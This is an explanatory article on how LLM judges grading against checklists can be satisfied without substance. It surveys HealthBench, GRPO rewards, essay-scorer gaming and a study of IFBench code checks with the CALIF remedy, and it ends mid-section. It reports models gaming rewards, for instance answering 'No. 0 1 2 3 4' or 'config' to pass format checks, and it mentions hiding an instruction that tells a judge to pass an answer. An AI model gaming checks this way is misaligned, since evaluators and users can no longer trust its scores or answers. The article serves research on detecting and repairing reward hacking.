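# How automated judges that grade by checklist can be satisfied without substance

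## How an automated judge grades against a checklist

In checklist grading, one language model, the judge, reads another model's output and decides whether it meets each requirement on a written list. A program then combines the verdicts into a grade. Companies and researchers use these grades to rank models, approve the work of automated agents and train new models. However, an output can earn credit for a requirement without serving its purpose. For example, a medical answer might get credit for telling a patient to watch for warning signs even though it names none.

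Each requirement on the checklist is called a criterion. The judge usually marks each criterion yes or no, and criteria often have numerical weights that set how much each one counts towards the grade. Most research papers call the checklist a "rubric", and some call the judge a "verifier".

Older automatic metrics compared a text with a reference answer, which works poorly for open-ended tasks, where two good answers may share almost no phrases. Researchers then began using strong language models as graders, with a general prompt such as a request to rate the answer from 1 to 10. According to Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, checklists developed gradually as these prompts became more specific, until many tasks had a separate list of criteria for each question.

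### Three uses of the grade

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, uses this method to test medical advice on a large scale. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Physicians wrote a checklist for each conversation. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports a total of 48,562 criteria, roughly ten per conversation. The model under test replies to the user's last message, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, judges the reply, according to the health-technology news site HTN (2025).

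HealthBench criteria carry weights from −10 to +10. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of one checklist, for a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. A reply earns 9 points for direct instruction on relieving the strain and improving posture, and 6 for suggesting less texting and more calls. It loses 5 for not advising the user to seek professional help if numbness or tingling develops. Under the grading instructions, reprinted in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), the judge decides only whether the undesirable thing described in a negative criterion is present, so a "yes" on the last criterion means that the recommendation is missing.

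A second use is the approval gate, where a grade decides whether a piece of work is finished. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* documents one in a commercial product. A customer gives an agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools) a checklist and a job, such as building a financial model of a company in a spreadsheet. When the agent delivers, a separate grader scores each criterion. The work ends if the result is "satisfied". If the result is "needs_revision", the agent gets an explanation of what failed and tries again, for three rounds by default and twenty at most. Anthropic tells customers to write criteria like "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" and to avoid ones like "The data looks good". The grader works from the deliverable. Anthropic hides the agent's reasoning from it so that the reasoning cannot sway the verdict, but this also hides any shortcuts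 the agent took.

The third use is training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of output that scored higher. The reward can come from comparing the result with the known answer for a mathematics problem, or from running tests for a program. Medical advice and scientific explanations can't be checked in these ways, so the checklist grade is used as the reward.

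### From verdicts to a single number

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the data company Scale AI, define the reward for one answer as follows:

$$R=\frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{k:\,w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is the judge's verdict, which is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if not. The first sum is the total weight of the positive criteria that the answer meets. The second is the total absolute weight of the negative criteria that it avoids. Dividing by the total absolute weight of all criteria keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

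In an invented example, a parent writes that a three-year-old has had a fever of 39 °C since last night and asks what to do. The checklist has four criteria. The answer names the warning signs and recommends frequent drinks, but leaves out medicine doses. It does not recommend aspirin, which doctors avoid for feverish children because of its link to Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness.

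| Criterion | Weight | Does it hold? | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the warning signs that call for urgent care | 5 | yes | 5 |
| Explains that the dose of fever medicine depends on the child's weight | 3 | no | 0 |
| Recommends frequent drinks | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Recommends aspirin | −4 | no | 4 |

The answer collects 11 of 14 possible points, a score of 0.79.

HealthBench uses a different rule, described in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025). It adds up the points, including negative ones, divides by the positive total alone and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The same answer would get 7 out of 10, or 0.70. A blank reply would score 0 under this rule but 4/14, or 0.29, under the formula above, because it doesn't recommend aspirin. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Apart from the effect of that limit, though, the two rules rank answers to any one question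 in the same order, because they only shift and stretch the same sum of points. In the data that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on, every weight was positive, so the second sum in their formula was always zero.

### How training uses the score

Both Mahmoud et al. and Wang et al. train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt (sixteen in Mahmoud et al.'s experiments), and the judge scores each one. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and usually divides the result by the spread of the scores. It then adjusts the model to make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

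Suppose the model writes four answers to the parent. The first is the one in the table, which scores 0.79. The second is identical but also recommends aspirin, and scores 7/14, or 0.50. The third recommends only drinks and scores 6/14, or 0.43. The fourth only tells the parent to ask a doctor and scores 0.29, the same as a blank reply. The average is 0.50, so training reinforces the first answer, discourages the third and fourth, and does neither to the second. The answer with dangerous advice does better in training than the thin but harmless third answer because whoever set the weights gave 5 points for the warning signs and deducted only 4 for the aspirin.

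Two features of this procedure affect how it can go wrong. First, only differences between answers in the group count, so the model learns nothing from a criterion that all the answers meet or all miss. Second, each answer gets a single reward. Wang and colleagues point out that this number does not identify which parts of the answer earned it, so a sentence that contributed nothing is reinforced as much as one that earned points.

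### The case for checklists

People who favour checklists point to problems with two alternatives. One is a reward model, a network trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers to rate quality with a single number. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, object that such models tend to overfit superficial features like length and formatting. The other is a holistic judgment, in which a language model reads the answer and gives it an overall mark. The judge must then work out what a good answer to the question would contain, a decision that whoever writes the list makes when there is a checklist.

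Once the checklist is written, the judge's job should be easier. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls for criteria that are atomic, meaning that each concerns a single aspect of the answer, and objective, so that a judge or even a program can settle them. Its example of a good criterion is "Does the text contain 3 commas?" The paper values ease of checking for a reason specific to training, where crediting a bad answer often does more damage than failing to credit a good one.

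People can also inspect a checklist grade. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, stress that a developer can see why an answer got its score and can change what the training rewards by editing the list. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, add that separate verdicts expose unreliable criteria and reduce the halo effect, where a good impression on one point influences the marks on others. In their test on questions about AI research, two judges disagreed on 27.9% of the verdicts about critical analysis but only 14–15% of those about enumeration and depth, a difference that an overall mark would have hidden.

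*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) goes further and calls checklist rewards "less prone to over-optimization" than holistic reward models, meaning that a model in training is less able to raise its score without improving. The paper makes this claim in passing, in its survey of related work, and supports it with a citation but no experiment.

### Checklists against overall judgments

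Viswanathan and colleagues took 130,000 instructions that real users had given to chatbots. For each one, small models wrote responses of varying quality, and a large model (Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) wrote a checklist of ways a response could fail, giving each criterion a weight from 0 to 100.

The same large model then acted as judge, scoring each response 25 times from 0 to 100 on every criterion, and the researchers averaged the scores. If a program could check a criterion, they averaged in its result too. The model being trained, the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had written two responses to each instruction, and the researchers kept the 40% of pairs whose scores differed most on at least one criterion. They trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization rather than GRPO. Direct preference optimization makes the higher-scoring response in a pair more likely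 relative to the lower-scoring one.

For comparison, they trained copies of the small model on other signals. The two most informative comparisons use the same judge, with nearly the same prompt but no checklist, and Skywork, a leading reward model. The benchmarks IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a model follows detailed constraints in an instruction, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval test general helpfulness.

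| Benchmark | Before training | Checklist | Same judge, no checklist | Skywork reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (strict, per instruction) | 79.9 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 78.5 |
| InFoBench (overall) | 78.1 | 84.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 75.3 | 70.3 | 69.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 51.0 | 55.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 36.2 | 28.8 | 44.8 |

Checklist training was the only method that improved the model on all five. In the study's clearest result, training with the same grader's overall mark instead of a checklist made the small model worse on every row. The programs do not explain the gap, because leaving them out lowered the FollowBench score only to 73.8.

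The paper's title overstates the results in its table. Skywork beat the checklist slightly on Arena-Hard and by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. It was also more accurate than the checklist scores on RewardBench, which tests how well a grader predicts which of two answers people prefer. The largest gains from checklists came on InFoBench and FollowBench. Both break an instruction into separate constraints and count how many a response satisfies, so these benchmarks resembled the training. The quality of the checklist also mattered. When the large model wrote checklists from the instruction alone, without first seeing flawed responses, the IFEval average ended slightly below where it started. The study also reports a warning sign from early runs, in which the model sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself.

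Gunjal and colleagues compared checklists with overall marks as rewards in GRPO training, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their best checklist method beat a plain mark from 1 to 10 on HealthBench by up to 31% in relative terms. That result is somewhat suspect because HealthBench also grades by checklist, and GPT-4o-mini was the grader there too. The gain of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with known answers, is smaller but more convincing.

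Another experiment in the same study separates the effect of checklists from that of reference answers. Without a reference answer, training on overall marks reached 23.9% on a held-out part of HealthBench, and training on checklists reached 32.0%. When the judge could compare each response with a reference answer, training on overall marks reached 31.7%, almost the same as checklists without one. Checklists that a model wrote using the reference answer did best, at 35.9%. Much of a checklist's benefit may therefore come from information about the right answer, which a judge can also get in other ways.

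The method that did best showed the judge the whole checklist and asked for one overall mark. Adding up separate verdicts by fixed weights, as in the formula above, did less well, and Gunjal and colleagues call such sums potentially "brittle". Their results support giving a judge written criteria more than they support using a weighted sum to calculate the mark.

The least favourable evidence comes from *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, in which Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested whether checklists bring judges closer to human graders, without studying their use in training. They tested eight judges and six ways of generating checklists, along with a selective policy that used a checklist only when a judge's repeated verdicts disagreed. Checklists tended to help judges pick the better of two responses, and six of the eight judges were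 least accurate without one. The selective policy made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type.

When the task was to score a single response from 1 to 5, the selective policy made no significant difference in any combination. For every judge, one type of checklist gave the best agreement with people and another gave the worst, with no checklist somewhere in between, so a poor checklist can be worse than none. These results are the relevant ones for benchmarks like HealthBench, approval gates and GRPO, which all score responses singly. However, the judges gave an overall rating after filling in the checklist, so nobody tested a weighted sum. The human ratings were also an unreliable standard, because the correlation among the expert graders was only 0.353 on the easier tasks and 0.519 on the harder ones.

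All three studies used old judges, from 2024 or the first weeks of 2025, and stronger judges may need less help from a checklist or make better use of it. On this evidence, checklists work better than asking a model for only a score, at least in training, but how much better depends heavily on who writes the checklist and what material they use.

### The score and the target

A checklist grade is a proxy for a target that people cannot measure directly. The target is the quality the checklist's author hoped to capture, which in the invented case is whether a worried parent can safely act on the answer. Mahmoud and colleagues observe that training pushes a model to pass the checklist as the judge applies it, "not to satisfy the latent objective the rubric is intended to approximate".

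The formula shows two ways the score can differ from the target. First, the judge's verdict, $g_k$, may be wrong. If the answer tells the parent only to "watch for warning signs", and the judge accepts this as naming them, the score is still 0.79, but the parent doesn't learn what the signs are. Second, the checklist can't cover everything. If the answer names every warning sign but also suggests leftover antibiotics, all four verdicts are correct, and the score is still 0.79 because no criterion mentions antibiotics.

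## What it means to meet a criterion without substance

An output shows surface compliance when it gets credit for a criterion without serving the purpose for which someone wrote that criterion. Three questions identify it:

1. Wording: does the output meet the criterion as written?
2. Credit: does the judge say that it does?
3. Purpose: does the output achieve what the criterion's author wanted?

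Surface compliance occurs when a judge gives an output credit for a criterion but the output doesn't serve the criterion's purpose. If the output doesn't meet the criterion's wording, the judge made an error. If it does, the judge was right to give credit and the criterion was too loose, which is called a checklist gap.

The table applies the questions to the parent with the feverish child and the criterion "Names the warning signs that call for urgent care". This criterion is meant to ensure that the parent can recognise an emergency.

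| What the answer tells the parent | Wording | Credit | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get help if the child is hard to wake, struggles to breathe or has a rash that doesn't fade under pressure | yes | yes | yes | Deserved credit |
| Watch for warning signs | no | yes | no | Surface compliance through judge error |
| Get help for obtundation, intercostal recession or non-blanching petechiae | yes | yes | no | Surface compliance through a checklist gap |
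| Call a nurse line now, and the nurse will go through the danger signs | no | yes | yes | Harmless judge error |
| The first answer again, but the judge overlooks the signs | yes | no | yes | Missed credit |

The third answer names much the same signs as the first but uses terms few parents know. The fourth shows that a judge error does not always produce surface compliance.

Some checklist gaps, such as the one that lets the leftover antibiotics through, don't show up in any single criterion. Catching them requires asking what the whole list is meant to achieve.

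These questions have no answer key, so researchers estimate the answers by comparing judges. Mahmoud and colleagues give the training judge and a panel of three stronger models the same outputs and criteria. They count a judge error when the training judge credits something the whole panel rejects. To find checklist gaps, they have strong models compare pairs of outputs, once with the checklist and once without it, and look for cases where the preference flips. Both methods can be wrong, because the three panel models may make the same mistake and a judge without a checklist has its own preferences.

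The boundary between the two faults also depends on how strictly one reads the wording. Shan and Shao define "linguistic reward hacking" as satisfying a checklist's literal wording while violating its intended meaning. That definition would cover only checklist gaps, but their examples include cases from Mahmoud and colleagues in which the judge credited answers that did not meet the wording at all. The two faults need different repairs, because a better judge will still credit the jargon in the table, and a better-written criterion won't help if the judge doesn't apply it.

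### Mistakes, adaptation and tampering

A model that misremembers a medicine dose and loses the point has made an ordinary mistake, but if the judge credits the wrong dose, the case fits the definition of surface compliance, even if the error was unintentional. A single case like this is weak evidence about the grading. The concern is when the same empty or wrong content keeps earning points.

Exam researchers have the same difficulty with people. In *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025) study memorised essay templates in the Pearson Test of English. They don't strictly count an off-topic essay as gaming, because the writer may have misunderstood the question or typed in the wrong box. Raters often give a template the benefit of the doubt at first and recognise it only after seeing several nearly identical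 essays. When raters read 4,000 essays twice and marked each as templated or not, the two readings agreed on only 77%.

Adapting to a known standard differs from meeting it without substance. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, warn against treating every effort to raise a score as gaming, because some of that effort is self-improvement. A checklist has worked if its reward leads a model to explain how doses depend on weight and parents can use the explanation.

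Tampering means interfering with the grader or its records, for example by overwriting a score or hiding an instruction in the answer that tells the judge to pass it. The definition so far cannot distinguish a hidden instruction from an ordinary judge error, because both give the same three answers. It must therefore also require that the judge awarded the credit by applying the criterion to the output's content. This requirement excludes a command that the judge follows, but still counts a vague phrase that the judge reads too generously as surface compliance.

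### Why no intent is needed

Selection by score can produce surface compliance even when no one wants to cheat, though the word "gaming" suggests that someone does. Suppose a model writes 100 answers to the parent. Ten name the warning signs, thirty only say to watch for them, and sixty mention neither. A lenient judge credits the first two kinds, and the developer trains a new model to imitate those forty answers.

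If the new model reproduces the proportions in the answers the judge kept, 75% of its answers will contain the empty phrase, up from 30%. The share that name the signs will also rise, from 10% to 25%, so the developer will see a real improvement along with the false one. Neither model needs any information about the judge for this to happen. A strict judge would have kept only the ten answers that name the signs.

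GRPO has a similar effect, but more gradually. Without any training, a company that tries twenty system prompts and keeps the one with the highest checklist score is also selecting for anything the judge credits too easily.

### Three hard cases

The first is a stock line telling the user to see a doctor. Shan and Shao quote a criterion that rewards advising the user to consult a healthcare provider before acting, and Mahmoud and colleagues note that boilerplate disclaimers can satisfy such criteria. But the line is good advice for someone whose neck pain comes with numbness in the arm. The answer to all three questions is yes, so the line is not surface compliance here, even if the model adds it to every answer.

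The definition concerns what the output does for the user, so a line of advice can have substance even if the model adds it by reflex. But if the model adds it to every answer, the credit is no evidence that the model can tell a dangerous symptom from a trivial one. An evaluator can check this by including questions where the advice would be pointless or would delay urgent care.

When a judge credits a real citation that doesn't support its claim, the cause can be either a judge error or a checklist gap, depending on how the criterion is worded. Suppose an answer gives a dose and cites a genuine paper about fever that never discusses doses. If the criterion is "Cites a peer-reviewed paper", the answer meets it, and the checklist has a gap. If the criterion is "Supports the dose with a peer-reviewed paper", the answer fails, and a judge that credits it has made an error. Mahmoud and colleagues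 found judges making this type of error, checking that the topic matched without verifying the specific claim. Stricter wording helps only if the judge can open the paper, because a judge that sees only the answer has to guess whether the paper supports the dose.

A student who studies only what the exam covers does know those topics, so no single answer shows surface compliance. Whether this is a problem depends on what the exam is for. If it covers everything the student needs to know, as a pilot's pre-flight checklist is meant to cover everything that needs checking, then the student is right to study only that. But most exams test a sample of the syllabus, and teachers use the result to estimate knowledge of the whole. That estimate is too high if the student knows the sample in advance.

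The education researcher Daniel Koretz, whom Kleinberg and Raghavan quote, distinguishes seven kinds of test preparation. Supporters of high-stakes tests want the first three: working more effectively, teaching more and working harder. The other four are reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating. Studying only the examined topics is reallocation, and its closest equivalent in checklist grading is a gap by omission. Like an exam, a list of ten criteria for a medical conversation covers only a sample of what makes a good answer.

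### When gaming pays

Kleinberg and Raghavan's model shows how a grading rule can favour real work or gaming. A person has a budget of effort $B$ and divides it among several actions, putting $x_j$ into action $j$. The grader can't see these choices. It sees only measured features, such as test scores, and combines them into a grade $H$:

$$F_i=f_i\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ji}\,x_j\Big),\qquad H=\sum_i \beta_i F_i$$

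Here $\alpha_{ji}$ is how much a unit of effort on action $j$ contributes to feature $F_i$, and $\beta_i$ is the weight the grader puts on that feature. The function $f_i$ always increases but may flatten out, so that extra effort brings smaller gains. The person divides their effort among the actions to get the highest grade.

In their classroom example, a teacher grades a student on a test and homework. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test score, an hour of copying homework from the internet adds 3 to the homework score, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. Studying is therefore the slower way to raise either score alone.

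To work this through, let each $f_i$ leave its input unchanged and give the student ten hours. Ten hours of studying bring 20 points on each piece of work, while ten hours of cheating bring 30 on the test and nothing on the homework. The final grade depends on the weights:

| Weight on test / homework | Ten hours cheating on the test | Ten hours studying | Ten hours copying homework |
|---|---|---|---|
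| 50% / 50% | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| 80% / 20% | 24 | 20 | 6 |

With equal weights, the student does best by studying. With 80% of the weight on the test, cheating gets a higher grade, although nothing about the student or the work has changed. Studying always scores 20, and cheating scores 30 times the test's weight, so cheating is the best choice when the test counts for more than two thirds of the grade. Copying is the best choice when the homework counts for more than two thirds.

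Sometimes no weights will get the student to study. If cheating and copying each brought 5 points an hour, the student could replace an hour of studying with 0.4 hours of each. Both scores would stay the same, and the student would have 0.2 hours left for more cheating. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such substitution is the only obstacle. Their test for an action is the least total effort, spent on any mix of actions, that raises every feature at least as much as one unit of that action does. If that effort is less than one unit, no grading rule in which higher features never lower the grade will get people to choose the action. If it equals one unit, some weighted sum of the features will.

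For checklists, this suggests that adjusting the weights helps mainly when honest work satisfies several criteria at once and each shortcut satisfies only one. In the model, a more complicated formula does no better than a weighted sum if it uses the same verdicts. Making shortcuts less productive is more reliable. If cheating and copying earned only 1.5 points an hour, studying would be the better choice under any weights. A judge that is harder to fool has the same effect.

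Kleinberg and Raghavan also doubt that secrecy is a robust defence, since people can infer a rule from its decisions. Training reveals the rule particularly fast because every answer is scored.

The model assumes that the grader knows how effort turns into features, and that the person knows the rule and responds perfectly. A language model in training doesn't budget hours, although selection by score can push it towards the same result. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes some of these assumptions. It studies pass/fail decisions, which are closer to an approval gate, and people who may not fully understand the rule.

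### Nonsense essays with top marks

Automated essay scoring had this problem well before language models became judges. E-rater, a program from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), scores essays by adding up weighted measurements of the text. Les Perelman, a retired director of writing programmes at MIT, objects that these measurements stand in for good writing without measuring it. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) writes that the program assessed vocabulary by the length and rarity of the words, and development by the number and length of the paragraphs. He compares this to judging how well read people are by the books on their shelves, which usually works, although anyone can buy books in bulk to look well read.

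In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates built the BABEL Generator, which turns one to three keywords into a fluent, meaningless essay. A typical sentence reads "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." He submitted 38 of its essays to ETS's paid practice site for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. All scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 got the top mark. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words, just under the site's limit.

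E-rater may have measured the word lengths and paragraphs correctly, so by its own measurements the failure resembles a checklist gap. But ETS told candidates that scoring emphasised critical thinking and analytical writing, and by that standard the failure was a judge error. The practice site also lacked a safeguard used in the real exam, where a human rater scores every essay and a second one steps in if the first disagrees with e-rater.

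ETS researchers replied in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). They confirmed the weakness on a much larger scale by generating 106,239 BABEL essays, most of which the 2014 version of e-rater scored 4 or 5. They then trained a detector on e-rater's measurements, and it separated 21,851 BABEL essays from 19,409 real ones without error.

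The detector also flagged only 90 of 434,656 essays by real exam candidates, according to the study's breakdown by task. Human raters had given all but one of those 90 the lowest score or declared them unscorable. (The abstract gives 76 as the number flagged, but that is the number for one of the five tasks.)

Perelman answered that the detector solves a problem that doesn't exist, because no candidate can run the generator in an exam room. Candidates can, however, memorise rare words and pad their paragraphs. ETS had some evidence that rare words make little difference. In an earlier experiment that Cahill and colleagues cite, replacing up to 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer synonyms left 80–90% of scores unchanged. But Perelman points out that 5% of a 200-word essay is only ten words, and Cahill and colleagues concede that their detector covers just one gaming strategy. Perelman's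 argument is stronger, because the detector recognises the generator's unusual vocabulary, while the newer e-rater still gave many of the nonsense essays a 4 or 5.

Pearson's experience with real candidates shows that detecting templates can change the advice candidates get. In a test on 106 essays, the detector that Samant and colleagues built caught 32 of the 55 that relied heavily on templates and wrongly flagged none of the others. After each update, its detection rate fell as candidates switched to new templates. But online coaches also increasingly told candidates that a template alone would not earn a high score, and that they had to address the question and write correct English. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's terms, the detector had made templates less productive relative to learning English.

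Some tricks that raised scores on older automated scorers don't work on those built on language models. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested their own company's system, which uses GPT-5-series models to score how students would handle difficult situations at work or in class. They altered 545 real responses and scored them again. Repeating the whole response lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82 on a five-point scale, and padding it with a restatement of the scenario made almost no difference. Adding a stock sentence promising to act in a respectful, non-confrontational and non-judgmental way, which students could do without thinking about the situation, raised the average slightly, to 3.28.

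## Checks that test form and ignore content

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, a benchmark prompt that asked for an explanation and required the response to contain exactly five numbers. The model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed. When they removed the number requirement, it wrote a substantial explanation. Three language-model judges rated that explanation 9.33 out of 10 on average and the five-number reply 2.00.

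The prompt comes from IFBench, a benchmark that adds constraints to ordinary requests and grades the responses with code checks, which are programs that test formal properties. The program correctly counted the numbers in DeepSeek's reply. The reply met the criterion as worded but explained nothing, so this is surface compliance through a checklist gap. Unless it has a bug, a code check never passes an output that fails the criterion, so code checks show what a checklist gap can do without judge error.

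Developers have good reasons to use such checks, which cost almost nothing to run and always give the same output the same verdict. According to Yoon and colleagues, the widely used model comparison site Artificial Analysis measures instruction following by IFBench's constraint score alone. A model that answered every request the way DeepSeek answered this one could top that ranking.

### Better scores, worse answers

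To see how common the problem is, Yoon and colleagues ran current frontier models on IFBench and had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rate how well each response answered the request. Models that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers. The models tested both with and without the constraints all did well without them, and adding the constraints lowered quality most for the models that satisfied the most constraints.

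This pattern could arise without any gaming, because meeting some constraints makes a response worse. A response that may not use any word more than five times can't be very long, and a model that ignores the rule avoids that limit. The models that follow constraints most closely would then lose the most quality, even if every model produced the best response it could.

The OLMo 3 family allows a closer comparison because its developers released checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from successive stages of training. Yoon and colleagues compared each of three checkpoints trained with direct preference optimization to its successor, which had also gone through reinforcement learning with rewards computed by programs. In all three pairs, the later checkpoint satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. The reinforcement learning also covered other tasks, so this comparison can't isolate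 the effect of the constraint checks.

The researchers therefore trained models themselves, using GRPO on 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. The reward was the share of constraints a response met. They used five setups: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without written reasoning before the answer, and Tülu 3 8B. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100. Quality, now rated by GPT-5.6 Sol alone, fell in all five setups, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

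The sample responses show that the models had learned to follow format rules without doing the task. One prompt was to define preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The trained model wrote the four words with "!?!?" before each and defined none of them. Another prompt was to explain what a piece of Python code does without using any word more than five times, and the trained model answered only "config".

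On the Python question, the model had already passed before training, with a reasonable explanation that scored 7 for quality. Training cut that score to 1 without improving compliance. On average, quality fell by 1.26 points where responses passed both before and after training, and by 2.05 points where only the later response passed. The 1.26-point drop is better evidence of gaming, because the original models had met the same constraints with better answers.

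Compliance rose most and quality fell most for constraints on individual words, where the original models did worst. The responses also became much shorter, which makes a limit on repetition easier to meet, since a one-word answer can't repeat a word six times.

### What the code check leaves out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain what is missing from the reward. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ a response. A good response is one that is probable given both the request and the constraints:

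$$\Pr(y\mid x,c)\;\propto\;\Pr(c\mid x,y)\,\Pr(y\mid x)$$

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The full rule also divides by the probability of the constraints given the request, but that number is the same for every response, so the best response is the one that maximizes

$$\log \Pr(c\mid x,y)+\log \Pr(y\mid x).$$

The first term concerns whether the response meets the constraints, which the code checks test. The second is how likely the response would be if the user had made the same request without constraints. "No. 0 1 2 3 4" scores perfectly on the first term and very poorly on the second, because hardly anyone would answer a request for an explanation that way. The code-check reward contains only the first term, so training can produce responses that do badly on the second without lowering the reward.

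A language model can estimate the second term because it assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The researchers gave the original model only the request and averaged the log-probabilities it assigned to the response's tokens. For Qwen3-1.7B without written reasoning, this average fell from −1.50 to −5.91 after training on code checks, which means the typical probability of a token fell from about 22% to 0.3%.

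Yoon and colleagues tried to repair the reward by adding the missing term. They gave responses that met at least one constraint a bonus that grew with their likelihood. The model learned to repeat itself. Once a phrase has appeared several times, a language model assigns probabilities close to 1 to the tokens in each new copy. Because the bonus used an average over tokens, more copies increased it. Responses more than tripled in length, and the share of distinct two-token sequences in them fell from 71% before training to 18%. Quality ended slightly lower than with code checks alone.

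### Likelihood with a floor and a ceiling

The proposed remedy, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), rewards a response for being about as likely as the original model's answers. Before training, the original model writes two responses to each prompt, one with the constraints and one without. It then scores both for likelihood given the request alone. The constrained response's score, $\ell_0$, becomes the floor, and the unconstrained response's score, $\ell_1$, becomes the ceiling.

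During training, let $v$ be the share of constraints that a new response meets and $\ell$ its likelihood score. The reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}v & \text{if } \ell<\ell_0\\ v+\alpha & \text{if } \ell_0\le\ell\le\ell_1 \text{ and } v>0\\ 0 & \text{if } \ell>\ell_1\end{cases}$$

with $\alpha$ set to 0.1. A response between the bounds that meets no constraint gets nothing. If the floor happens to lie above the ceiling, no response gets the bonus, and those above the ceiling still get zero.

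Suppose CALIF scores responses to a prompt with one constraint, using a likelihood floor of −1.5 and a ceiling of −0.8. A bare list of numbers that meets the constraint, with a likelihood of −5, scores 1. An explanation that also meets it, with a likelihood of −1.1, scores 1.1. A repetitive response at −0.4 scores 0. If a group contains only the first two kinds of response, GRPO reinforces the explanation and discourages the list. But a good explanation that breaks the constraint by including six numbers also scores 0, so CALIF still rewards the bare list more.

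The results for Qwen3-1.7B without written reasoning show what each bound contributes:

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Average log-likelihood | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Code checks only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Code checks plus unbounded likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the floor | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
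| CALIF without the ceiling | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Without the floor, the model went back to very short responses. Without the ceiling, responses became longer and more predictable, and quality fell.

Across all five setups, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 34.64 and left quality almost unchanged, at 4.59. This gain is less than half of what training on code checks alone achieved. Some of the additional gain from code checks alone was surely worthless, since it came from responses like "config", but nobody has measured how much.

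A simpler defence, the KL penalty, did worse. Developers often add this penalty to lower the reward as the trained model's behaviour drifts from the original's. When Yoon and colleagues made it strong enough to restore the small Qwen model's quality to 3.98, the model barely learned anything, with constraint satisfaction rising only from 22.22 to 23.00.

The quality ratings come from a single language model, which is a weakness. Yoon and colleagues therefore also tested the models on three benchmarks that grade by checklist and cover more than formal constraints. CALIF beat the original models on 40 of 45 measures, while training on code checks alone beat them on 14. Training on code checks alone did better than CALIF on four measures, all of which concerned format, which is closest to what the programs test.

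The researchers also compared CALIF with a bonus from a language-model judge, which was either a larger Qwen model or the original model judging itself. CALIF beat both on 10 of 11 measures for Tülu 3 8B and on 7 of 11 for Qwen3-4B with reasoning. Quality ratings were higher with the larger judge than with CALIF, but that judge used the same prompt in training that the researchers used to measure quality.

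CALIF detects when a model has stopped answering the question, but likelihood is a poor guide to whether an answer is true. A fluent explanation with one wrong figure may be nearly as likely as the correct version. The ceiling also relies on the original model answering the bare request well, so a response could lose all its reward for being clearer and more natural than anything that model would have written.

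### A gate that never blocked anything

Models can get past a form check without being trained against it. *Evaluation Theater*, a 2026 conference paper, tests such a gate in a simulation of security work, where language models give verdicts and sometimes revise them. The gate was meant to ensure that a model had dealt with all the evidence. It measured how completely the model's structured output addressed each item.

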